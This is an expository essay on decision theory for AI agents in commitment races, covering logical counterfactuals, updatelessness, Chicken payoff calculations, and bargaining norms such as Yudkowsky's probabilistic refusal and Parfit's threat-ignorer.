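Agents without the chicken rule are open to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but agents with the rule fail at Troll Bridge. These examples show that an agent can know its own code and surroundings perfectly and still be confidently wrong about what its other options lead to. They don't show that real agents would make such mistakes in a commitment race.

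### Taking the dependence as given

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares designed a decision theory that can be used before anyone has solved the problem of logical counterfactuals. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent asks what would happen if the function it computes when it decides had a different output. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 because they compute the same function, although neither affects the other. An accurate prediction of an agent matches its decision for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relationship subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from coincidence, such as two calculators both being pink.

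The theory represents these relationships as a graph, with arrows from each fact to the facts that depend on it. If *D* is the output of the agent's decision function, the agent chooses the act *a* that maximises

E[*U* | do(*D* = *a*)],

where "do" means setting *D* to *a*, recalculating everything that the arrows lead to, and leaving the rest alone. In Chicken, an arrow would run from the agent's policy to a best-responder's move, but not to the move of a rock that always goes straight. With this graph, Press is easy to score. The best-responder would swerve and the rock would not.

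The agent needs the graph before it can start, and the paper gives no method for constructing it. The paper describes finding one as "perhaps the largest open problem" in functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares considered the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians readily discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. People can also tell when someone is predicting them and think about how their choices bear on the prediction. An agent may only need to answer narrow questions of that kind.

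To avoid impossible suppositions, the two also considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision procedure. This doesn't help, because the predictor has studied the procedure the agent actually uses. The agent would still have to imagine the predictor reaching a different conclusion about that procedure.

Drawing the graph would be hard even for an agent with excellent information. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent written in another programming language, or in deliberately obscure code. Some opponents match the agent only most of the time, and others rely on an imperfect model of it without referring to its code. Each should depend on the agent to some degree, but there is no general rule for how much.

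Soares and Fallenstein also tried replacing the graph with a search for proofs about what each policy leads to. Applied to other programs, this method can give ridiculous advice. Suppose a program always outputs Low, and that High would yield 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Once the method has proved that the program never outputs Medium, it can prove that Medium yields 3, and it may recommend Medium over High.

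In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai lists how to define logical counterfactuals as an open problem, separate from commitment races. Dai also asks whether an agent using such a definition would make reasonable decisions. Another problem Dai lists is that people can't see their own source code, so they can't treat their correlations with others as well-defined mathematical problems.

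### Asking an earlier state of belief

Demski took a different view in a section added to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* in 2017. On this view, an agent can answer every "what if" question it needs to with ordinary conditional probability, provided it uses beliefs from before it knew what it would do. On day 1,000, an agent's market hasn't settled which policy the agent will select, so it gives "I select Press" a probability above zero and can estimate how likely the opponent is to swerve on that assumption. By day one million, the market may have calculated the opponent's move, and its estimate of that move will then no longer depend on the agent's choice. Demski was suspicious of special theories of counterfactuals because they let their designers build in whatever answer they want.

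The drawback is that different days give different answers. Suppose that on day 100 the market's estimates reflect only the fact that the agent and its opponent come from the same company, and they give a probability of 0.8 that the opponent would press if the agent did. By day 1,000 they also reflect the fact that the opponent simulates other programs and responds to them, and the probability is 0.1. Press is worth 0.8 by the first estimate and 3.6 by the second, and 3.6 is more than Deter can ever yield. Demski accepted that no stage gives the one correct answer, though some seem to have most of the properties people want from a counterfactual. A designer would therefore have to choose which day to use instead of defining counterfactuals, and how to make that choice is an unsolved problem.

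Soto has argued that the dependence is partly relative to the observer. An agent can check a belief about the digits of pi by calculating them, but the only way to check a belief about what would happen if it pressed is to press. It can never test its beliefs about what would have happened if it had taken a different action. Two agents might therefore agree on every mathematical fact they can check and still disagree about what each would do if the other acted differently.

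In one of Soto's examples, a program considers a commitment that it hopes will encourage cooperation. It predicts, from patterns it has learned in other programs, that its opponent would react badly, so it drops the idea. The opponent, however, would have predicted a friendly response. The two fail to cooperate, and neither learns anything from the failure, because the commitment never happened. Soto was mildly optimistic that very capable agents would reason similarly enough to avoid this. Setting commitment races aside, Soto put the chance that superintelligences would fail to coordinate for this reason at about 20 percent.

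More recent work also leaves part of the dependence to the agent's starting beliefs. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions together with everything else in their world. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In one example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over. Each starts with a probability α that its opponent has the same policy as itself. Let *m* be the probability, by its prior, that an unrelated policy would keep defecting for ever against an opponent that always defects. The result depends on whether

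α > *m* / (1 + *m*).

For example, if *m* is 0.25, the threshold is 0.2. Above it, both agents may defect for a while, but each identical move makes it more likely that they are the same, and they eventually cooperate for good. At or below it, they defect forever. Neither outcome contradicts what the agents believe, so experience won't move them from one to the other.

Meulemans and colleagues favour a high α for copies, because the description of a world with two identical agents is about half as long as that of a world with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument is reasonable for a prior that favours simple worlds, but it is weaker when the two agents have different designers.

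To define an equilibrium in which the agents' beliefs about each other are accurate, the theory must also specify what would happen after acts that an agent never takes. Meulemans and colleagues take this from a "dependency distribution", which is an input to the theory, like the graph in functional decision theory. It comes from outside the agents and might reflect genetic kinship, for example, or a designer's decision to train an agent against itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a related agent, a version of the idealised learner AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as what it will perceive. The paper finds some positive results as well as negative ones, although researchers had usually assumed without proof that such an agent would fail.

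### Whether knowing the dependence would end the race

Suppose someone solved the problem, and agents could find out exactly how each opponent's move depends on their own policy. A simple example illustrates why they might still race. As in an earlier case, 60 percent of opponents yield regardless. Of the other 40 percent, a share *r* predict the agent's policy and make the best response to it, and the rest press regardless. The predictors swerve against Press and Deter, and go straight against Yield. The expected payoffs are:

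- Press: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4*r* × 4 = 2.4 + 1.6*r*
- Deter: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4*r* × 3 + 0.4(1 − *r*) × 0.7 = 2.08 + 0.92*r*
- Yield: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2

| Share *r* who predict and respond | Press | Deter | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 2.80 | 2.31 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 2.54 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.20 |

An agent that wrongly set *r* at zero would prefer Yield to Deter, although Deter is better once *r* exceeds about 0.13. A correct theory of the dependence would correct this mistake. But Press is the best of the three for every value of *r*, and its lead over Deter grows from 0.32 to 1 as *r* increases. Aggression works on best-responders, so an agent that learns there are more of them has more reason to press. Two such agents would crash if they met, even if both had the right value of *r* for everyone else.

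The policy of reading the opponent's code and doing the opposite still averages 2.8 here for every value of *r*, so Press averages more when *r* is above one quarter.

The example depends on the assumptions that no opponent plays Deter and that the population is fixed, so the yielders keep yielding however many agents press. It also leaves out opponents that are bound to reach the same decision as the agent, which again count against pressing. With *r* at one half, Deter beats Press once the agent has more than about an 18 percent chance of meeting such an opponent.

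The kind of dependence therefore matters as much as the amount. Pressing helps the agent against an opponent that responds to its policy and hurts it against one that reasons as it does, so an agent that mistakes the second kind of opponent for the first will crash. The remedy needs some estimate of these relationships, but the estimate could come from conditioning on early beliefs or from experience with similar programs, without a general theory of logical counterfactuals. In a population like the one above, the agents would still race even with a perfect estimate.

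Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which an agent that predicts its opponent extremely well still gets the smaller payoff. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. A human plays against an updateless agent that can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about the agent except that it is a very powerful predictor, and so writes 9, expecting the agent to predict this and write 1, which it does.

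Replying 1 is the agent's best option if the human would have written 9 whatever the agent's policy was. But if a policy of refusing such offers would have given the agent a different reputation, and the human would then have written 5, the agent chose badly. The human can't run the agent's code, so the human's choice can depend on the agent's policy only through a vague idea of how updateless agents behave. It is unclear how much one agent's policy affects that idea, and the agent can't work this out just by simulating the human more accurately.

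## The case for updating on computations but not on observations

The agent that replied 1 to the human's 9 made the best use of a correct calculation. Some people would accept losses like this if the agent could then trust its own reasoning everywhere else. In a discussion with Martín Soto, one commenter proposed that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but update on everything it computes. The commenter saw the appeal of treating empirical and logical uncertainty alike, but found the consequences of logical updatelessness so messy that updating on all of logic seemed good by comparison.

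In the notation used for policy selection, such an agent chooses the policy π that maximises

E<sub>*n*</sub>[*U* | the agent selects π],

where the beliefs of day *n* take in every calculation the agent has made so far but none of its observations. Policy selection uses the beliefs of an early day, *f*(*n*), instead.

The commenter's proposal also answers Kokotajlo's question about which knowledge an agent should remove when it imagines its earlier self. The agent should remove all its observations and keep all its mathematical knowledge. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) instead describes updateless agents as making the choices their past selves would have agreed to with all the information the agents have now. Taken literally, this description means the past self would know how the coin had landed.

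### What the agent keeps and what it gives up

The commenter's proposal handles the Newcomb-like problems that people are most likely to meet, in which someone's treatment of you depends on a prediction of what you will do. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who is very good at reading faces finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if she expects you to pay her $100 on arrival. An agent that updates on having arrived has no reason to pay once it is in town. The driver foresees this and leaves it in the desert. An empirically updateless agent would pay, so it gets the lift.

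*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* treats this as equivalent to a problem with two open boxes. One contains $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see the million. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory would take both boxes, so they find the second one empty.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) analyses these problems with diagrams that include an agent's decision rules as well as its decisions. According to the paper, to do well here an agent has to choose a rule rather than a single act, and it has to stop conditioning on its observations when it chooses. The second condition is needed because a hitchhiker who has arrived in town and picks the best rule for people already in town will pick one that doesn't pay. An agent can meet both conditions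 without ignoring any mathematics.

The agent loses the bet on the trillionth digit of pi, which was worth $450 by its earlier beliefs. The commenter accepted this loss because such bets seemed unlikely to be common. Every decision theory loses in some situation. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes a powerful Omega that destroys any agent it judges to be using some decision theory X, where X can be any theory.

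A positive reason to update on computations is also that an agent can't judge a policy without calculating how other programs respond to it. Suppose an agent has copies of a thousand programs that it may meet in Chicken. After a quick look, it guesses that 80 percent yield and the rest press. After running them, it finds that only 30 percent yield, which makes Press worth 1.2 and Yield 1.6. An agent that updates on its computations switches to Yield. A logically updateless agent that had settled on Press would keep pressing unless its original policy provided for this discovery.

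Soto replied that nobody is likely to offer bets on pi, but equivalent situations might be common when agents bargain. The commenter asked for an example of logical updatelessness helping, because Soto's own example seemed to show it leading to terrible decisions. In Chicken, it can help or hurt. An agent that settles on Deter before it computes can get 3 from an opponent that would otherwise have pressed, but two agents that both settle on Press crash.

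### When the agent computes that its opponent will press

Empirical updatelessness doesn't protect an agent that has had its opponent's code from the start and works out that the opponent always goes straight. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that a payoff table like the one for Chicken represents a single decision by each player that doesn't depend on any observation. The agent therefore swerves and gets 1, and its opponent gets 4.

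The opponent's author may have counted on this response, even if the code doesn't show it. Authors who commit early can therefore exploit any agent that simply makes the best response to what it computes.

The result can differ if the code arrives after the agent's prior is fixed. Suppose half of all authors are stubborn and always send a program that presses. The other half are strategic and send either a program that presses or one that swerves, whichever will do better against the agent's policy. The agent can compute exactly what the program it receives will do, but it is updateless about which program arrived.

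| Response to a program that presses | Stubborn author (50%) | Strategic author (50%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| **Go straight with probability 0.3** | 0.7 | 3 | 1.85 |

The agent chooses the second response. If it then receives a program that presses, it sometimes goes straight, because that policy would have led a strategic author to send a different program.

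So the agent resists pressure that it observes but gives in to pressure that it can deduce from what it already knows. A strategic author would exploit this difference if possible. For example, a company that had sold the same ruthless program for years could rely on new agents being built with knowledge of it. Those agents could deduce what they would face before they received any code, and they would swerve. A designer can limit the problem by giving the agent a prior that contains as little as possible about particular opponents, but the choice of prior then matters again.

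### Whether thinking is never penalised

The commenter's other main reason was that an agent which updates on its computations is never discouraged from thinking clearly, so commitment races "bottom out in a reasonable way". This argument has some merit, because an agent that best-responds to what it has computed never crashes into a player whose commitment it has found. The committed player gets 4 and the agent gets 1, for a total of 5, compared with 6 when both swerve and 0 when both press. If the crash is the worst thing about a race, a world of such agents is much safer than one where agents press because of early guesses.

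But the agent may still have a reason not to think. In the earlier example, an agent expected 2.4 if it didn't read its opponent's code and 1 if it did, because the opponent would press against a reader. Reading hurt the agent because it updated on its computations. Such an agent will want to commit itself before it reads, or, if it can't commit, may at least want its opponent to know that it hasn't read the code.

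The commenter also suggested that if bets on logical coins turned out to be common, the agent could precommit, for example by building another agent that would pay. However, an agent that can build a program to pay on an even digit of pi can also build one to play Press, so the ability to commit that would win it the bets also brings back the incentive to commit before thinking.

### Whether an ordinary precommitment would be enough

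To withstand a race, this kind of agent needs a way to make pressing unprofitable for its opponent even after it has computed that the opponent presses. A rule of refusing unfair demands could do this if the agent followed it regardless of what it computed. The agent could also bind itself beforehand, for example by handing the game to a successor that plays Deter.

An agent facing the two open boxes may realise that it would have liked to precommit, and act as though it had, even if it never did. The proposal allows this for observations but not for computations. Once the agent has computed that its opponent presses, the beliefs it uses to choose a policy include that fact, and Deter looks worse than swerving. To follow Deter, the agent would have to actually precommit.

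Another way to fill the gap would be to change what the agent cares about. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats updateless behaviour as something like cooperating with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. An agent that valued this cooperation could update on every calculation and still play Deter out of loyalty to its past self, which hadn't yet done the calculations. It would need to know which past self to be loyal to, since its selves from an hour ago and from last year may have wanted different things.

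Soto objected that the agent has to choose any precommitment before it has thought much, so it might choose badly. The commenter agreed that precommitment was no real solution and was willing to lose some value. An evidential decision theorist in a world full of open-box problems would be in a similar position, and would also look for external ways to bind itself.

The objection is less serious if the agent commits only to Deter than if it fixes a policy for every calculation it will ever make. Deter concerns only opponents committed to going straight, so the agent remains free to update on the rest of mathematics. If the commitment is a mistake, the agent loses 0.3 each time it meets a rock. The agent also needs to know very little to commit sensibly. Deter beats Yield as long as there are more than three best-responders for every twenty rocks, and an agent may be able to roughly judge whether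 this holds without studying any particular opponent.

An agent that is free to choose its precommitment may not choose this one. If it expects mostly best-responders and a few rocks, it will build a successor that plays Press, and two such successors will crash when they meet. An ordinary precommitment is therefore enough only if the agent also has a reason to prefer a moderate one.

### Where observation ends and computation begins

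Soto also doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between observed and computed facts. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no sharp line separates truths that depend only on meaning from truths that depend on how the world is, because our beliefs form a web and we test them together. An agent that runs its opponent's program and gets the answer "straight" has learned this partly by calculation, but it has also relied on the physical fact that its memory chips work properly.

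The commenter saw no difficulty in defining an agent that updates on its internal calculations but not on its observations, provided we specify a prior over possible universes and a channel through which observations arrive. Another participant counted as observations only what an agent with unlimited computing power could still learn, which includes how a coin landed but not a digit of pi.

The reply works well for a program with a clearly labelled input, but it takes the input channel as given. Soares and Fallenstein list this among the assumptions of choosing policies at all, since a policy assigns acts to observations and something must first identify the observations. An agent that uses an outside calculator, or saves its working to a disk and reads it back later, gets the results of computations through its input. The designer has to decide whether to count such results as computations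 or as observations.

The decision matters because the agent may respond in opposite ways to the same fact. Suppose Omega, which is always honest, tells the agent that the trillionth digit of pi is even and asks for the $100. Omega's statement is an observation, so the agent doesn't update on it. It still treats odd and even as equally likely when it compares policies, so it pays. If it checks the digit itself first, it updates on the result and refuses. According to its prior, the agent does better if it doesn't check, so here too it has a reason not to think.

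Soto was unsure whether the philosophical problem would cause practical trouble, and was willing to assume that all the superintelligences that matter would classify facts the same way. The commenter thought they didn't need to agree, since they could discuss borderline cases. The commenter seems right on this point. Even a perfectly sharp line would leave the agent open to exploitation, because an opponent that knew where the line was could say nothing about its commitment and let the agent work it out from the opponent's code.

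### If other agents don't forgo the advantage

Soto's more serious worry was that other agents might not give up the gains from logical updatelessness. The commenter asked why it would matter if some agents were updateless about logic, and which game Soto had in mind.

Suppose that in a game of Chicken, agents that update on their computations can settle on both swerving when they meet, so that each gets 3. An agent that settles on Press before computing anything gets 4 against one of these agents, which gets 1. If two agents that press first meet, they crash. The choice between updating on computations and pressing first therefore has the same payoffs as Chicken itself, and pressing first does better until half the population does it.

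Soto would have been happy to update on logic if every other agent were sure to do so and could reliably deter exploitation. Agents might all come to regard exploiting one another's calculations as unacceptable, but Soto didn't think this very likely, because they might start from different priors and commit before their beliefs converged. Even so, Soto thought almost all deliberation would very probably be safe in practice, because of the particular values and rules of thumb that agents use. If so, agents that update on their computations will rarely meet the opponents most dangerous to them.

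### Updating on everything

A more radical view is that agents should update on observations as well. According to Soto, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann thinks we should drop talk of counterfactuals entirely and be completely updateful. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) don't go that far in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, but they defend a principle that leads in that direction. Under this principle, which they call austerity, a model of an agent's choices should include only events that the agent considers possible.

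Their target is the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which an agent has to rank every way of assigning consequences to states of the world. This includes absurd acts such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. They prefer a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent ranks propositions, including propositions about its own choices. The expected utility of a proposition *A* is

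*v*(*A*) / *P*(*A*),

where *P*(*A*) is its probability and *v*(*A*) is the total value of the ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability. If the agent is certain that *A* is false, this is zero divided by zero, and the framework leaves *A* out.

In Chicken, an agent that has become certain its opponent will go straight no longer considers the possibility that the opponent swerves. It can compare only swerving, worth 1, with going straight, worth 0. Similarly, a fully updating agent that learns a coin has landed heads no longer considers tails, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Herrmann and colleagues note that the framework allows more than one decision rule.

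In the discussion of the post, a defender of austerity argued that much of what sounds like talk about counterfactuals is about the future. Suppose you choose between two rooms, one containing $100, and learn that you picked the empty one. "I should have chosen the other room" can mean that you expect the other room to be the better choice next time. A reader asked whether such an agent would therefore get no more than $1,000 the first time it faced the two open boxes, and then learn to modify itself to do better in similar situations.

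In repeated games of Chicken, this would be a reasonable way to learn. An agent that yields gets 1, and may notice that yielding attracts opponents who press. It can then go straight three times in ten against such opponents, which lowers its expected payoff in the present game by 0.3. If this persuades one later opponent to swerve instead of pressing, the agent gets 3 from that game instead of 1, so the policy is worthwhile if the chance of persuading one is more than 15 percent. The agent does not need to be updateless to do this, because it is influencing games it has yet to play.

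The agent can't learn this way if it has only one important encounter, or if later opponents never find out what it did. It would then have to bind itself before the encounter, using everything it knew at the time. If it needed a great deal of mathematics to see that it should bind itself, it would at least know that mathematics when it committed. An agent that could rewrite itself from the moment it was switched on might see the need much sooner, while it still knew almost nothing about its opponents.

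## Norms for refusing unfair demands

An agent that binds itself while it still knows little about its opponents needs a simple rule. One candidate is a bargaining norm, a rule for which demands to make, accept or refuse that applies regardless of who committed first. The most discussed norm in this debate is Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

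### Refusing just often enough

Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6. A responder that always accepts such demands will keep receiving them. The reference article *Ultimatum game* points out that if responders always refused them, two agents whose ideas of a fair share differed by one cent would get nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts the demand for $6 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so it would have done better to ask for $5. With an acceptance rate of 83 percent, the proposer expects $4.98 and the responder $3.32.

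If the responder thinks the proposer's fair share is *F* and the proposer demands a larger amount *D*, the responder accepts with a probability just under *F*/*D*. The responder sets the probability slightly further below *F*/*D* for larger demands, so the proposer's expected payoff always falls slightly as its demand rises. The responder ignores when the proposer committed to its demand, so the proposer gains nothing by committing early.

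People refuse unfair offers too, and mostly more often than the rule requires. The article gives these acceptance rates from one experiment:

| Proposer's demand | Limit under the rule | People's acceptance rate | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always accept | 96% | $4.80 |
| $6 | 5/6 (83%) | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | 5/7 (71%) | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | 5/8 (63%) | 27% | $2.16 |
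| $9 | 5/9 (56%) | 20% | $1.80 |

People are much more willing to accept $2 if they know that the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more. They seem to respond to the proposer's choice as well as to the amount. The article makes a similar distinction in its own rule. An agent should often refuse a machine that someone built to insist on $9, but it would be silly to refuse a field's harvest because it was unfairly small.

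The same formula works for Chicken. If the fair outcome is 3 each, a driver who presses is demanding 4, so its opponent should give way with a probability below 3/4. If the opponent goes straight with probability *h*, the pressing driver expects 4(1 − *h*), which is less than 3 when *h* is above 1/4. Deter's 0.3 is just above this threshold.

The threshold depends on the opponent's payoffs. If winning were worth 6 to the opponent instead of 4, pressing against Deter would yield it 4.2 on average, and *h* would have to exceed one half to discourage it. If a crash gave each driver a payoff of −100, going straight slightly more than once in 104 encounters would be enough. Refusals would then be rarer but crashes much worse, and against a driver who presses, the refuser would give up about 0.97 on average, compared with 0.25 when a crash has a payoff of 0. *How to Give in to Threats* (2024),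 by Mikhail Samin, advises an agent that knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs to refuse outright. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* includes a reader's objection that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car should obviously swerve.

The rule also needs adjusting when the proposer can make another offer. A proposer could average about $7.22 by demanding $9, which the responder accepts five times in nine, and offering an even split whenever the responder refuses. The responder therefore has to judge the whole series of offers as one demand. That is hard to do without turning down honest second offers, since a proposer may make a better offer after learning something new.

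### How many agents must uphold the norm

Whether the norm stops the race depends on how many agents follow it. Suppose a share *y* of a population plays Yield, a share *d* plays Deter and a share *c* plays Press. Agents meet at random, and none of them adjusts its policy to the individual it meets. The expected payoffs are:

- Press: 4*y* + 2.8*d*
- Yield: 3*y* + 3*d* + *c*
- Deter: 3*y* + 3*d* + 0.7*c*

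Press does better than Yield when

*y* > *c* + 0.2*d*.

Yielders make pressing profitable, while the other pressers and the deterrers make it less so. Four populations illustrate the condition:

| Yield | Deter | Press | Value of Press | Value of Yield | Value of Deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 2.92 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 3.16 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.48 | 2.60 | 2.54 |
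| 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.85 |

When nobody presses, the norm holds as long as there are at least five deterrers for every yielder. But if a share *c* of agents press, Deter earns 0.3*c* less per encounter than Yield, because deterrers crash into pressers and yielders don't. If one agent in ten presses, the difference is only 0.03, but every agent would still rather leave deterring to the others. If deterrers keep switching to Yield, pressing eventually becomes profitable. Once no deterrers are left, the population settles at half Yield and half Press, with an average payoff of 2. A lone agent that returned to Deter would get only 1.85.

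Deterrers can make up for some yielders by refusing more often. If nobody presses yet, they must refuse with a probability *h* above 1/(4(1 − *y*)), which is 0.375 when a third of the population yields. If more than three quarters yield, pressing stays profitable even when everyone else always refuses. *Ultimatum game* suggests that people may be so harsh because they need to make up for those who yield. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $3 with probability 0.7, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but "doves" accept it with probability 0.9, which gives the proposer $6.30. If more than one responder in fourteen is a dove, offering $3 pays better than offering $5.

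An agent can more easily justify the losses it takes from upholding the norm when its opponents can predict its individual policy. As in the earlier comparison with rocks, those losses are offset if only a few best-responders swerve where they would otherwise have pressed. If opponents know only how the population behaves on average, the individual deterrer gets no such benefit, and its losses mostly protect others.

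### Two fair divisions of the same money

The arithmetic so far assumes that the agents agree on what is fair. Suppose instead that agents X and Y can choose any amounts *x* and *y* that add up to no more than $10, but Y can't use more than $5. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product *xy*, which gives (5, 5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the agents shares in proportion to the most that each could get. X could get at most 10 and Y at most 5, so the ratio is two to one, and the division is about (6.67, 3.33). Without the limit on Y, both solutions would give (5, 5), so the disagreement is about whether the limit matters. Y can argue that the limit only removes outcomes that nobody was proposing. X can reply that an even split gives Y the most Y could have had, but gives X only half of what X could have had.

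Theorists have defended axioms that support each argument. But if X insists on 6.67 and Y insists on 5, they are asking for 11.67 in total. They can come into conflict without either being greedy, like Kokotajlo's two AIs that go to war over what counts as bullying.

Probabilistic refusal leaves both agents better off in such a disagreement than fixed demands would, since fixed demands guarantee that both get nothing. If X proposes its preferred division, Y accepts about three quarters of the time, so X expects 5 and Y expects 2.5. If Y proposes, X accepts about two thirds of the time, and each expects 3.33. When a coin toss decides who proposes, X averages 4.17 and Y averages 2.92. Each would still have done better by accepting the other's standard, since X would then have received 5, or Y 3.33, so choosing a standard of fairness is itself a game of Chicken.

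Yudkowsky's earlier version of the idea wastes less. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) considers four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 12 and mutual defection gives each 8. If the opponent insists on an outcome of (9, 14), Yudkowsky would refuse, because accepting would reward the opponent for its demand. But he would accept (10, 11), which is worse than the fair result for both players, so the opponent gains nothing by having a skewed idea of fairness.

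Each agent can prepare a list of such concessions, starting with its own fair outcome and making each step slightly worse for the other side. In the example above, X's list runs down from (6.67, 3.33) and Y's from (5, 5), and they can meet just below (5, 3.33). Each then gets slightly less than the other thinks it deserves. One commenter proposed removing the small penalties and settling at exactly (5, 3.33). Others objected that an agent would then lose nothing by lowering its idea of the other's fair share, and might do so out of spite or to make a threat.

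Some waste may be unavoidable. According to *Ultimatum game*, Yudkowsky was responding to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can both capture all the available gains and give agents no incentive to lie about what they want. The norm also needs a separate definition of fairness. Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition of the fair result, and *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalises the post, assigns each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

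Human standards of fairness also vary. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares how two groups, one of them Kenyan farmers, played the ultimatum game. Almost half of the farmers refused an offer of 30 percent, and attitudes to fairness seemed to differ between the groups. Even advanced AIs might disagree about a fair split, so DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* looks for ways to limit the damage from such disagreements.

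### Punishing another agent's idea of fairness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks people often overestimate what the norm can do. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same norm or the opponent chooses its policy in response to the agent's. But an agent that follows the norm avoids choosing its own policy in response to the opponent's, to avoid being exploited, and the opponent may have reasoned the same way. Two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves.

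Soto made a related objection in a discussion with Yudkowsky. An agent that refuses unfair demands is trying to shape its opponent's incentives, but the opponent can likewise give the agent an incentive to change its standard of fairness. Suppose you are splitting $10, and you think your fair share is $5 while your opponent thinks it is $4. The opponent reads your policy before the game and offers you $4 if you would accept that for certain. If you would accept only five times in six, it walks away half the time and offers $4 otherwise. Keeping your standard then earns you an average of 1/2 × 5/6 × $4 = $1.67, compared with $4 if you adopt your opponent's. The opponent also loses money, averaging $2.50 when it could have had $5 by offering an even split. Each player's policy gives the other a reason to back down, but it benefits the player only if the other does.

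Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents wouldn't compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. They would give their opponents no reason to try, and wouldn't be tempted to try it themselves. If an opponent was foolish enough to try anyway, no level of sophistication would change the agents' behaviour. Soto answered that the agent that refuses also loses money. Soto also thought that never rewarding sophistication was itself an idea of fairness, one level up, and saw no reason why most superintelligences should share it. A new AI that expected most others to simulate it and respond to its policy might prefer to be stubborn.

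Yudkowsky's reply shows why nobody should set out to punish an agent already known to be immovable. It doesn't cover an opponent that committed to punishment before learning this, perhaps because its prior contained many agents that would give way. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* described the positions of threatener and target as symmetric at first sight, because each wants a policy that doesn't depend on the other's. The symmetry may break, for example because targets could cooperate with one another. DiGiovanni also expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them. How much this helps depends on whether capable agents come to share a norm.

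### Refusing after deterrence has failed

Even an agent with the right norm may meet an opponent that presses its demand anyway. Going straight can then no longer deter that opponent and may cause a crash. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he distinguished threats from warnings. When I say I will do something unless you comply, I am giving a warning if doing it would be worse only for you, and making a threat if it would be worse for both of us. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is usually giving a warning, while a driver who vows to go straight whatever happens is making a threat.

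Parfit imagined two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out threats, and uses a bomb to force the other to work as a slave. The slave can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats, because threatening them would then be pointless. This works until the threat-fulfiller momentarily forgets about the change and demands a coconut, threatening to blow them both up. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this threat, so a disposition can be worth having even though some of the acts it leads to are irrational.

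The philosopher David Gauthier proposed judging such acts by the dispositions or plans they belong to. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. One will help with the neighbour's harvest only if there is reason to expect help in return, but the neighbour is about to move to Florida and will gain nothing by returning the favour. If the neighbour judges each act only by its later consequences, he cannot sincerely promise to return the help, and each farmer harvests alone. Gauthier concluded that returning the help is rational because it belongs to the best overall course of action the neighbour could have chosen.

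The farmer who keeps this promise still ends up better off than one who harvests alone, but the threat-ignorer who dies over a coconut does not benefit from refusing. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, recounts that Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the fatal threat would be rational. Gauthier later required the agent to have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made its life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that the disposition had once saved the threat-ignorer's life and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. It would still be rational under Gauthier's revised principle to keep the coconut and die, even though giving it up would soon lead to freedom.

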